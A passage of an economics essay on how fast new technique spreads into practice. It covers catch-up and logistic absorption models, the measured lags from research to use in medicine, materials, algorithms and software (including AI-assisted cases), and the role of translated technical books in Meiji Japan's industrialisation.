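This looks like a minor change, and when A is close to T it is one. But 1 − A/T can never exceed one, so practice can never grow faster than φ. If φ is greater than g, the ratio T/A settles at φ/(φ − g). With g at 2 per cent and φ at 5 per cent, T is 67 per cent above A and the lag is about 26 years. If g rises to 6 per cent, there is no steady state. After fifty years T is six times A, the lag is about 30 years and both are still increasing. (When g exactly equals φ, the ratio also grows without limit. The draft gives it as constant in this borderline case, but that does not follow from the draft's own equation.)

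Benhabib and Spiegel offer two reasons why absorption might work this way. The latest technique may not suit a country that is far behind, for instance because it has much less capital per worker. Techniques may also spread like infections, through contact between users and non-users, so they spread slowly while there are few users to learn from. If AI could teach a technique as well as an experienced user can, a shortage of users would slow its spread much less. AI would then change the form of the equation as well as the value of φ.

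### How to tell the two forms apart

Measuring today's gap would not show which equation is right. A gap of 40 per cent fits the catch-up equation with φ at 5 per cent and the logistic equation with φ at 7 per cent. If g then trebles, T ends up 2.2 times A under the catch-up equation and 7 times A under the logistic equation. Even five years after the change, practice would be growing at 3.3 per cent under the first and 2.8 per cent under the second, a difference so small that productivity statistics might not reveal it.

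Places that are very far behind provide better evidence. Under the catch-up equation they should improve fastest, while under the logistic equation their growth should level off. Benhabib and Spiegel wrote a formula that contains both:

growth from absorption = (φ/s)(1 − (A/T)^s)

Setting s to −1 gives the catch-up equation, and setting it to 1 gives the logistic one. They then estimated s from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. In their main estimates s was 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether they allowed for progress common to all countries. Both figures were significantly above zero at the 10 per cent level, and neither differed significantly from 1. This favours the logistic form, though not strongly, and the result became less certain when they controlled for geography, life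 expectancy and openness to trade.

They also calculated that a country whose adults averaged less than 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 would absorb technology too slowly to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 did fall further behind, whereas 49 of the 84 countries in the whole sample grew faster than the United States. But they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the countries below the threshold also had other troubles, such as Mozambique's long civil war. US productivity is also an imperfect stand-in for T, since not all American firms use the best known technique.

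A sharper test would be to study an industry in which AI suddenly raises g. The results would favour Nelson and Phelps if practice kept accelerating as the gap widened, and the logistic form if practice accelerated for a while and then its growth rate levelled off. Researchers would need to follow the industry for a decade or so and check that AI had not raised φ at the same time.

### If discovery depends on practice

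Nelson and Phelps treat g as given, but inventors learn from techniques in use, as physicists learned from the steam engine. A simple way to add this feedback is to let T grow more slowly when practice falls behind:

(dT/dt)/T = b(A/T)^θ

Here b is how fast T would grow if practice were fully up to date, and θ is how much discovery depends on practice. When θ is zero, this is the original model. Koschnick's estimates suggest that practice helped theory from about 1740, but they are about the innovativeness of book titles, so they can't be used to set θ.

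Suppose θ is 1, φ is 5 per cent and b is 2.8 per cent, which again gives 2 per cent growth and a 40 per cent gap. If AI trebles b, long-run growth rises only to 4.4 per cent, because slow absorption now holds back discovery too, and the gap widens to 89 per cent. If AI trebles φ instead, long-run growth rises to 2.4 per cent. In the original model, φ has no effect on long-run growth.

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, reaches a stronger result by considering inventors' profits. In the model, a new product is expensive to make until producers gain experience, and they can learn only so much from each product. When invention is cheap or markets are very large, invention outpaces experience. The newest products then stay costly for longer and earn their inventors less, so invention slows to the pace of learning. At that point a subsidy for invention does not raise long-run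 growth, and presumably AI that only made invention cheaper wouldn't either; it would have to help people learn to produce things. Young points out that in 1869, a century after Watt's separate condenser, waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2 per cent of the primary power in American manufacturing.

### Skills, sectors and skipped steps

These equations account for tacit skill only implicitly, through φ. In the catch-up equation, A can never fall while T is above it, but people can lose know-how when the last practitioners retire or stop practising. φ also need not stay constant. If newer methods take longer to learn by hand, it will fall as T rises.

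The models also have one T and one φ for a whole economy. Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, used firm data from 13 countries and found that the least productive firms do catch up, but more slowly in digital and skill-intensive industries. Averaging φ over such differences understates the gap. If g is 6 per cent everywhere, but φ is 15 per cent in half of the industries and 5 per cent in the rest, the gaps are 40 and 120 per cent, an average of 80. Putting the average φ of 10 per cent into the formula gives only 60. More recent models often share this limitation. In *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence* (2026), for example, people adopt techniques by imitating one another, but they are all alike and techniques spread through only one channel.

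Finally, a single scale from A to T cannot represent skipping steps, as many countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines to every home. Skipping could make catch-up much faster than these equations allow. Comin (2016) considers its potential over-hyped in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, because new technologies now reach poor countries sooner but people there use them less intensively. A clinic that goes straight to an AI diagnostic system may avoid years of acquiring older equipment, but it still needs staff who can act on the diagnosis.

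## The lag from a finding to a working technique, before AI and with it

Nelson and Phelps took as given the rate g at which the best known technique improves, but g depends on turning findings into techniques as well as on discovery. AI now produces findings in very large numbers. If a finding still takes ten years to become a technique, g will not rise for ten years. It may not rise much even then if the laboratories and hospitals that convert findings are already busy.

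### Where the clock starts and stops

Economists' estimates of this lag run from about 6 years to about 28, mainly because they time different things.

James Adams measured the lag between scientific papers and the productivity of whole industries. The method, which Adams (2005) describes in *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production*, treats stocks of past knowledge as an input to production, much like labour or machinery. For *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), Adams built the stocks by counting papers in each science, with more weight on the sciences whose graduates an industry employed. Adams then looked for the delay at which the stock best explained the industry's productivity growth. The best fit was a delay of about 20 years, or about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. Part of that time is adoption, because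 productivity rises only once many factories use a technique. Adams and Sveikauskas (1993), in *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs*, found a similar sequence, in which scientific advances raised industrial research first and output later.

In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. About 11 per cent of new products and 9 per cent of new processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. For these, the average time from the academic finding to the first commercial use was 7 years. Instruments took 4.2 years, drugs 8.8 and metals 9.8. The ranking of industries is uncertain, since the sample had only six metals firms, and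 metals took 5.1 years where academic research had helped but was not essential.

Two of Mansfield's definitions shorten the lag he measured. He counted a finding as "recent" only if it came within 15 years of the product's launch, which excluded slower cases. If a product needed several findings, he measured the lag from the last one, which leaves out the years between the earlier findings and that one. The 15-year limit may not matter much, because an older study without it found a lag of 7.2 years. Mansfield later repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986–94, and the lag had fallen significantly, according to AcaWiki's summary of that paper, *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

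Patent citations make it possible to measure the lag for many more findings. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million American patents to 32 million papers through citations. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1, an older paper cited by that one is at distance 2, and so on. Four fifths of all papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent. Direct links span about 6 years on average, and indirect ones usually less than 20. Patents are less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other science, but many link to it indirectly.

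These averages cover only the findings that somebody used. They also stop at the patent application, which shows that an inventor has thought of a use but not that the invention works well enough to sell. The measured lag also depends on who added the citation. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) examined patents that cite research on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use software and devices. The average lag was 10.5 years and growing, but it was 6 years for references that patent examiners had added and 11.8 for those from inventors. In biomedicine, *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that clinical papers took 10.5 years to receive their first patent citation, longer than papers in basic science, even though clinical research is closer to use. One likely reason is that companies patent a compound before they try it on patients, which makes patent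 citations a poor measure of how quickly clinical research is put to use.

### Seventeen years in medicine

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that three estimates of 17 years measured different things. Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of papers, each citing the one before. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for developing a drug. The table lists these estimates with the other measures and Cockburn and Henderson's histories of individual drugs.

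| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Publication of a paper | Application for a patent that cites it | 6 |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial use | 7 |
| Wratschko | Discovery of a drug | First sale | 12 (10 to 17) |
| Balas and Boren | Original research | Use in practice | 17 |
| Grant and colleagues | Oldest of four generations of papers | Newest generation | 17 (13 to 21) |
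| Adams | Publication of papers | Rise in an industry's productivity | 20 |
| Cockburn and Henderson | Science that made a drug possible | First sale | 28 (11 to 67) |

Balas and Boren got their figure of 17 years by adding up studies of separate stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that including the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Of the 23 papers, only Balas and Boren's gave an estimate that ended with use in practice. Most of the others stopped at a publication, a guideline or a regulator's approval. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement on 17 years partly reflects how far back citation records and memories reach, which would limit how long a lag any of the studies could find.

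Averages also hide large differences between treatments. Experts took six years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks once the evidence was there, but doctors gave the drug lidocaine preventively for 25 years without evidence. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports more recent figures from Hong Kong, which average 14 years for health research, with 12 in clinical medicine and 19 in dentistry. These figures come from case studies of research that had an impact, so they exclude failures. Seventeen years is a reasonable order of magnitude for the whole route from research to ordinary treatment, but it is too long for converting a finding into a working technique, because it includes time spent persuading doctors.

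### What fills the time

Testing takes up most of the time for drugs. One study that Morris and colleagues collected looked at American drugs from the 1980s and 1990s. It found that companies took 6 years to get from the first clinical tests to an application for approval, and another year and a half to get the approval. The review therefore took a fifth of that time, although the regulator's rules also determine how much testing a company must do. For an earlier group of drugs, the review had taken about two years.

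Some of the delay comes from writing up and publishing results. In a set of American AIDS trials, the median trial took 2.6 years to run. The researchers then took 1.4 years to submit a paper, and journals took another 0.8 years to publish it. AI could plausibly remove much of the delay between finishing a trial and submitting the paper. It could also help people find research outside their own field, where they seldom look. Adams reports that researchers are 10 to 100 times more likely to cite a given paper from their own field than one from another.

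Other delays are physical. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but manufacturers couldn't make penicillin in quantity until the 1940s, after they had found better strains of the mould and learned to grow it in deep tanks. A technique may also need parts that nobody can make yet, such as the accurately bored cylinders in Watt's engine. Other delays occur because nobody has a reason to do the work. The firms Mansfield surveyed thought their products would have come at least nine years later without academic research, largely because no company stood to profit from doing that research itself.

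These waits can be shortened. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genome being published, because companies overlapped the stages of testing and built production lines before they had results. Governments carried much of the financial risk. The scientists also drew on decades of earlier work on coronaviruses and messenger RNA, and the lag is much longer if measured from that work.

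A shorter lag is worth a lot. Mansfield assumed that a year of academic research costs C, pays nothing for 7 years, and then brings a benefit X in each of eight years, until someone else would have made the same findings anyway. The rate of return is the interest rate i that solves

X × [1/(1 + i)⁷ + 1/(1 + i)⁸ + … + 1/(1 + i)¹⁴] = C

Mansfield roughly estimated the return at 28 per cent a year. With the same costs and benefits but a lag of 3 years, it would be about 57 per cent.

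How far AI can shorten the lag depends on how long each test takes. Developers usually work in rounds, in which they design a version, test it and change it, so roughly

conversion time = number of rounds × (time to design + time to test)

Suppose a technique needs ten rounds of design and testing, and each design takes four weeks. If a test takes one day, AI that designs instantly cuts the total from 290 days to 10. If a test takes a year, the same AI cuts the total from 10.8 years to 10. In the second case, AI would help much more by producing better designs that reduced the number of rounds.

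### Drugs

Before AI, drug companies had made discovery much cheaper without getting more drugs. Mokyr's Nobel lecture included a chart of "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). Scannell and colleagues coined the name in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), where they found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same decades, chemists learned to make and screen vastly more molecules, and gene sequencing became enormously cheaper. One of their explanations is that companies relied too much on screening molecules against a single protein, which was fast but poorly predicted what would help patients.

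Early results on whether AI will break this pattern are mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), counted 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

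With only ten trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. The pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but no better than people at identifying which biological process to interfere with. Companies may also have chosen well-understood targets for their first AI projects, which would inflate the phase I figure. If both rates hold and the phase III success rate stays the same, Jayatunga and colleagues estimate that 9 to 18 per cent of molecules entering trials would reach approval, instead of 5 to 10 per cent. That would be a larger gain than most of the time savings companies advertise.

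The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and reached the first human trial in under 30 months. In a phase IIa trial of 71 patients, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 people, the trial was mainly designed to check safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that patients live with for years.

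Another candidate, REC-994, did worse. Recursion, which uses machine learning to analyse images of cells, tested it against a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans suggested a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. The most advanced candidate is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus and Schrödinger found with physics-based simulation and some machine learning. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the pill had met its main goals in two phase III trials. Whether it counts as an AI drug is partly a matter of judgement, because molecular simulation is much older than current AI methods.

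The time saving is modest so far. By Wratschko's average, a drug takes about 12 years to go from discovery to sale, including about 7.5 years of trials and review. If every company reached its first trial in 30 months, as Insilico did, the total would fall to about 10 years, and faster discovery alone could not bring it below about 7.5.

### Predicted crystals and automated laboratories

The 2.2 million crystals that Mokyr cited as an example of AI's contribution show how many findings can be held up at the same step. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023), the Google DeepMind paper on GNoME, reported that about 381,000 of them were stable, meaning that no mixture of other known compounds with the same atoms would have lower energy. The calculation is for absolute zero and doesn't show that a crystal would be useful.

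By the time of publication, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, about one in 500 of the stable ones. They weren't acting on GNoME's predictions, so their work is evidence that the predictions can be right, but not that they led anyone to make a material. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little that was new, credible and useful at once. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that made them impractical for manufacturers. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and replied that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. That reply is compatible with Cheetham and Seshadri's main complaint, which was about usefulness.

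A search model from Adams and Sveikauskas helps explain why a longer list of predicted crystals adds so little. A firm's research programme fails if none of its n projects beats its existing method. If each project falls short with probability G, the programme fails with probability Gⁿ. Suppose one crystal in 1,000 is useful. A laboratory that can make and test 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a useful one, however many thousands of predictions it has to choose from. If a better prediction model recommends crystals of which one in 50 is useful, that chance rises to 64 per cent. Testing 1,000 of the original crystals would raise it about as much, to 63 per cent.

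Automated laboratories take the second approach and try to raise n. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes and heats powders with robots, identifies the products by X-ray diffraction, and adjusts its recipes when they fail. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that it had made no new material. The predicted crystals had each element in its own position, while about two thirds of the samples were probably known compounds in which the elements are mixed at random over the same positions. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the laboratory, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better and said that the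 aim had been to show what a robot could do alone. The robots sped up the synthesis, but experts were still needed to identify the products.

More recent laboratories have done better with narrower goals and easier measurements. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), Delgado-Licona and colleagues kept chemicals flowing through a reactor and measured them continuously, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. They collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. That shortens each round, which helps regardless of what the software is trying to find.

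In February 2026 OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins from the contents of broken-up cells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent below the previous best. The result is a working technique, because other laboratories can follow the recipe. Conditions were close to ideal, though. The protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield almost for free, and each test uses a tiny drop of liquid. OpenAI showed the saving for only one protein, and a factory would still have to test whether the recipe works in large volumes.

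### Algorithms that nobody runs yet

In autumn 2026 AI systems settled several of the best-known questions about how fast algorithms can be. None of the answers seems to have changed practice by early December 2026, although algorithms should be much easier than crystals to turn into working technique, since a programmer can test one in minutes. The reasons have little to do with the difficulty of testing.

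The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Checking every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n, and OpenAI refuted it in October. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation affected theorists immediately, because many results on the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. Engineers who check chip designs with 3-SAT solvers rarely meet the worst cases that the hypothesis was about, because their problems have a lot of regular structure, which existing solvers exploit. A better bound for the worst case may therefore not give them a faster program.

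The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners compute it constantly. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n data points. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) covers OpenAI's proof in November that about n√(log n) steps are enough and that no method of the usual kind can do better. For a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method could reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5 at most. It will be slower if each of its steps takes more than 4.5 times as long as a step of the standard method. When engineers adopted the standard method in the 1960s, it replaced n² steps with n log n, a reduction by a factor of about 50,000 for a million points. Programmers have also spent decades fitting the standard method to the way processors move data in memory, which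 isn't included in a count of steps.

Linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities, and airlines and refineries rely on it. The usual method, called simplex, moves along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, describes two results that OpenAI released in November. One disproves the conjecture that a short path always connects any two corners, so no version of the simplex method can be fast on every problem. The other is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. Both answer old questions, but commercial software already solves most practical problems quickly, so a company will switch only if the new algorithm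 is faster on its own problems.

Two months is also a short time, and programmers may yet find practical versions. An algorithm found by AI can come into use quickly when its goal is practical from the start. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes programs, runs them, and builds on those that score best. When Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, Google's data centres had already been using a rule it had found for assigning jobs to computers for over a year. The rule was recovering 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average. Google could score each proposed rule against records of past workloads, so a good score already meant the rule was useful.

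### Software flaws and the Bun port

In software security, the finding is a flaw in a program and the technique is a fix that removes it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and a researcher can usually confirm one by showing that an attack works. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, or about 4 per cent, against 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. The count comes from VulnCheck, a security firm that was critical of the project. It includes flaws that maintainers had only just learned of, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the list.

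Even with those allowances, findings seem to be arriving faster than people can handle them. A maintainer has to understand the report, decide how serious it is, and change the code without breaking the programs that depend on it. Many do this unpaid. Large companies have more capacity: according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any previous full year. The backlog therefore depends partly on who has to fix the flaws. Users must then install the fixes, which adds a further delay.

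The port of Bun shows how fast conversion can be when there are almost no obstacles. Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript, the main language of websites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code, and one engineer supervised it. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could write, or even read carefully, without AI.

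Finished code is already a working technique, so there was nothing left to build once the new version was written. The old version also specified what the new one had to do, and a computer could compare the two at every step. Few other projects have both advantages. Anthropic owns Bun, so the maintainer and the maker of the AI also both wanted the port finished, unlike the volunteers who receive reports of flaws. The port is better evidence of how fast AI can rewrite a known technique than of how fast it can invent one, since Sumner's team already knew that everything in Bun could work.

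### Where findings queue

These cases fit the simple formula for conversion time fairly well. In software, a test takes seconds, and AI has cut conversion time from months to days. With mixtures in a robotic laboratory, a round of tests takes days or weeks, and useful improvements arrive within months. Chemists can make a new crystal within days, but a manufacturer who wants to put it in a battery must also learn to make it cheaply and see how it ages. With drugs, the final tests take years because diseases progress over years. AI therefore has to help mainly through better guesses, and the phase II results do not yet show that its guesses are better.

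cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, notices a similar gradient one step earlier, in discovery itself. AI developers can train a model well on tasks where a computer can cheaply check the answer, such as proofs, and less well where experts have to judge it. One example is Kosmos, an automated research system from 2025. Its statements were accurate 85 per cent of the time when they concerned data analysis, but only 57.9 per cent of the time when they interpreted what several results meant together. Somebody has to find the wrong ones before anyone spends money on a trial. So AI tends to be best at discovery in the fields where conversion is already easy, and in the others it adds both more findings and more checking.

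When findings arrive faster than people can test them, the queue of untested findings grows, and speeding up discovery makes it grow faster. A larger pool can still help if people can predict which candidates are likely to work, because choosing the most promising 50 of 100,000 is better than taking the only 50 available. Drug companies had no reliable way to rank candidates when they began mass screening, and Scannell and colleagues' figures suggest that the extra candidates were of little use then. In the slow fields, improving the ranking or finding an early measurement that reliably predicts the final result may therefore be more useful than producing more candidates.

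Even findings that are easy to test can go unused. Research on human–computer interaction mostly concerns software and devices that are easy to try out, yet inventors took more than a decade to cite it. The maintainers with unread flaw reports could test most fixes in an afternoon. In both cases, somebody had to notice the information and have a reason to act on it. AI can more easily help people notice it than give them a reason to act.

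The difference between fast and slow fields may also grow. cpwalker cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI, which would explain part of the difference in output. But if the shift in topics is real, the fields with the slowest tests could lose some people who might have found ways to speed up those tests.

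## What happened when know-how was written down

A technique that works in one country can stay out of reach in another for decades, as French plate glass did in Britain. Writing it down helps only if people elsewhere can get the text, read it and act on it. In a few historical cases, one of these steps suddenly became much easier. Those cases are a guide to what AI might achieve by translating and explaining existing texts.

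### The cost of the first book

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) takes its account of codification largely from the economists Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray. In their account, someone has to develop words for the new ideas and write the text, and readers have to learn enough to follow it. After that, printers can copy the text cheaply.

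For translated books, we can write this as

average cost of a copy = F/(B × N) + W/N + C

where F is the cost of creating the vocabulary, W is the cost of translating one book and C is the cost of printing one copy. B is the number of books that use the vocabulary, and N is the number of copies of each. Suppose that F is 10,000, W is 100 and C is 1. If a publisher pays for everything and sells 100 copies of a single book, each copy costs 102. If 600 books share the vocabulary, each copy costs about 2.2.

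No publisher wants to pay for coining technical terms, because rivals can use them for free. Rivals can also paraphrase a finished translation and sell it as their own. Private publishers will therefore tend to produce too few technical books, especially in a language that has none yet.

### How Japan got its technical books

Japan opened to Western trade in 1858, and the Meiji government took power ten years later, but neither event had much effect on what the country exported. In 1883, primary products such as unprocessed farm goods still made up about 80 per cent of exports. Manufacturing's share then tripled in 13 years and stayed at around 60 per cent until the Second World War. None of the 37 countries and colonies that Juhász and colleagues studied had a comparable shift between 1880 and 1910.

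To look for an explanation, they used library catalogues to count books on industry, technology, applied science, commerce and agriculture in 33 languages, leaving out pure science and medicine. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Arabic had only 71. Japanese had similarly few, and even in 1880 it had only half as many as Spanish had in 1870.

Translators into Japanese lacked words they needed, such as ones for "telegraph," "railway" and "steam engine." A French reader could guess what "telegraph" meant from its Greek roots, but Japanese had no such roots, and spelling out the English sound would have meant nothing to readers. Translators also had to agree on one Japanese word for each foreign one, or readers of one book would have been confused by the next.

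The old regime had started work on both problems after American warships arrived in 1853. It set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, whose translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. In 1866, for example, Fukuzawa Yukichi combined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make *denshin*, the word for telegraph. The institute's first English–Japanese dictionary came out in 1862 in only 200 copies, and a larger printing followed in 1866. A dictionary with two to three times as many words appeared in 1871.

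The Japanese language had been gaining about 100 new words a year. That rate barely changed after the Americans showed the Japanese a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854. It rose to about 500 in the 1860s and passed 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary. Seeing the machines was evidently not enough to enable people to write about them.

The government also paid for much of the translation. Juhász and colleagues found that the state employed 74 per cent of the translators they could identify who worked on technical books between 1870 and 1885. Japanese translators had completed 8 Western technical books by 1860 and 608 by 1900. The national library's collection of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. By then the country had readers for them, since 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls were enrolled in elementary school. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid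 for much of this. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per head as China, which could not have afforded the same programme.

### Which industries had the most to learn

If written technique mattered, it should have helped cotton spinners more than charcoal burners, because British inventors had transformed spinning and left charcoal almost alone. Juhász and colleagues measured this by comparing two sets of English texts. One was a collection of 460 technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, sorted by industry. The other was the official summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set into a list of numbers recording how often each word and two-word phrase occurred, with less weight on words that occur everywhere. An industry's "British patent relevance" is then

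relevance = (P · M) / (‖P‖ ‖M‖)

where P is the list for the patents and M is the list for the industry's manuals. The score is 1 if the two use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while lead, spices and charcoal scored below 0.01. No Japanese text enters the calculation, so the score can't be high merely because translators favoured industries that were already doing well.

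Among 71 Japanese industries, those with a relevance score one standard deviation higher saw their exports grow 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and about 1910. Their productivity grew 1.2 points faster, though Juhász and colleagues had to infer productivity from trade flows. The difference in export growth is very large, presumably in part because many of these industries had exported very little at the start. Relevance explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth between industries. The result holds when only manufacturing industries are counted, when textiles are left out, and when later British or American patents replace the early ones.

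The results for other regions are less clear. Where most people spoke one of the four well-supplied languages, a higher score was associated with export growth only about 0.8 points a year faster, which is almost no relationship. In the remaining regions outside Japan, it was associated with growth 7 points a year slower. The difference of about 8 points between the two groups is the evidence that books helped. Countries without them shifted away from the industries that Britain had transformed, while countries with them roughly held their position. Only Japan moved strongly towards these industries. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it started later and had more to learn.

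They then tested whether some lasting feature of Japan, such as high literacy before 1868, could explain the result. If so, the pattern should have been there from the start. But between 1875 and 1880, the industries with the most to learn grew more slowly than others, as they did in the rest of Asia. Over the period from 1875 to 1890, there was no clear relationship between how much an industry had to learn and how fast it grew. From 1895, the relationship was strongly positive.

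This rules out fixed national traits fairly well, but not other things that matured in the 1880s, such as the first generation of Japanese engineers, to the same degree. Industrial growth may also have caused some of the growth in books, because a new cotton industry creates customers for books about cotton, and most of the new technical books were not translations. The dictionaries are harder to explain this way because they came well before the factories.

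Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to written technique was probably necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. They use China to show that it was not sufficient. China's stock of technical books grew from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s, largely through a state programme that resembled Japan's, but economic growth did not pick up until after 1976. They blame Mao's policies, and it is hard to disagree. The evidence that books were necessary is weaker, because only one country outside the four language groups industrialised in this period.

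### The cotton mills with the wrong adviser

Cotton spinning was among the industries with the most to gain from British technique, and Japan's first mills did badly for about a decade. *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth* (Braguinsky, 2015) traced the source of technical knowledge for 73 of the 93 firms that operated before 1899.

From 1878 the Japanese government built model mills and sold British machines to private owners on easy terms. In 1882 it founded a spinners' association to spread good practice. Its technical adviser was Ishikawa Masatatsu, who had studied in Nagasaki and apparently knew Dutch but no English. When he once needed to read an English document on cotton spinning, the translation took a year.

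Ishikawa recommended water power, which limited where owners could build and failed in dry seasons. He also recommended machines whose rollers suited medium-length American cotton fibres, although the mills used short Japanese ones. Between 1883 and 1886, the mills that he or his associates guided produced about 25 per cent less per spindle and about 10 per cent less per worker than other government-aided mills.

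Osaka Spinning, a private company founded by the industrialist Shibusawa Eiichi, did much better. Shibusawa persuaded Yamanobe Takeo, a young family acquaintance studying in London, to switch to mechanical engineering and then work shifts in a Lancashire mill. Yamanobe chose steam power and had the British manufacturer Platt Brothers adapt its machines to Japanese cotton. A veteran Platt engineer came to supervise the installation. The mill opened in 1883, and by 1886 it was making 46 per cent of the industry's yarn.

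The government withdrew that year, and Yamanobe soon became chairman of the association. The association kept sharing information in much the same way, but its advice was now good. New mills quickly bought ring-spinning machines, since they only had to order what the leading firms had ordered. Using longer Indian and American fibres was harder, because each mill had to learn how to mix different kinds of cotton. In 1893, these fibres' share of the cotton was more than twice as high in mills guided by college-trained engineers as in other mills. By 1898 the differences in productivity had disappeared, partly because weaker firms had closed or sold out, but the engineers' mills were still more than two and a half times larger than the others.

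Some early trouble was probably unavoidable. *Technology adoption and productivity growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) found that French cotton spinners also had low and very uneven productivity while they worked out by trial and error how to organise a factory around the new machines. But this learning period can't explain why Ishikawa's mills did worse than their neighbours, or why Osaka Spinning made money almost from the beginning.

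### Books or engineers

Both studies of Japan discuss Ishikawa, but Juhász and colleagues cite the year-long translation he waited for as an example of how language kept technique out of reach, while Braguinsky considers Ishikawa himself a large part of the problem.

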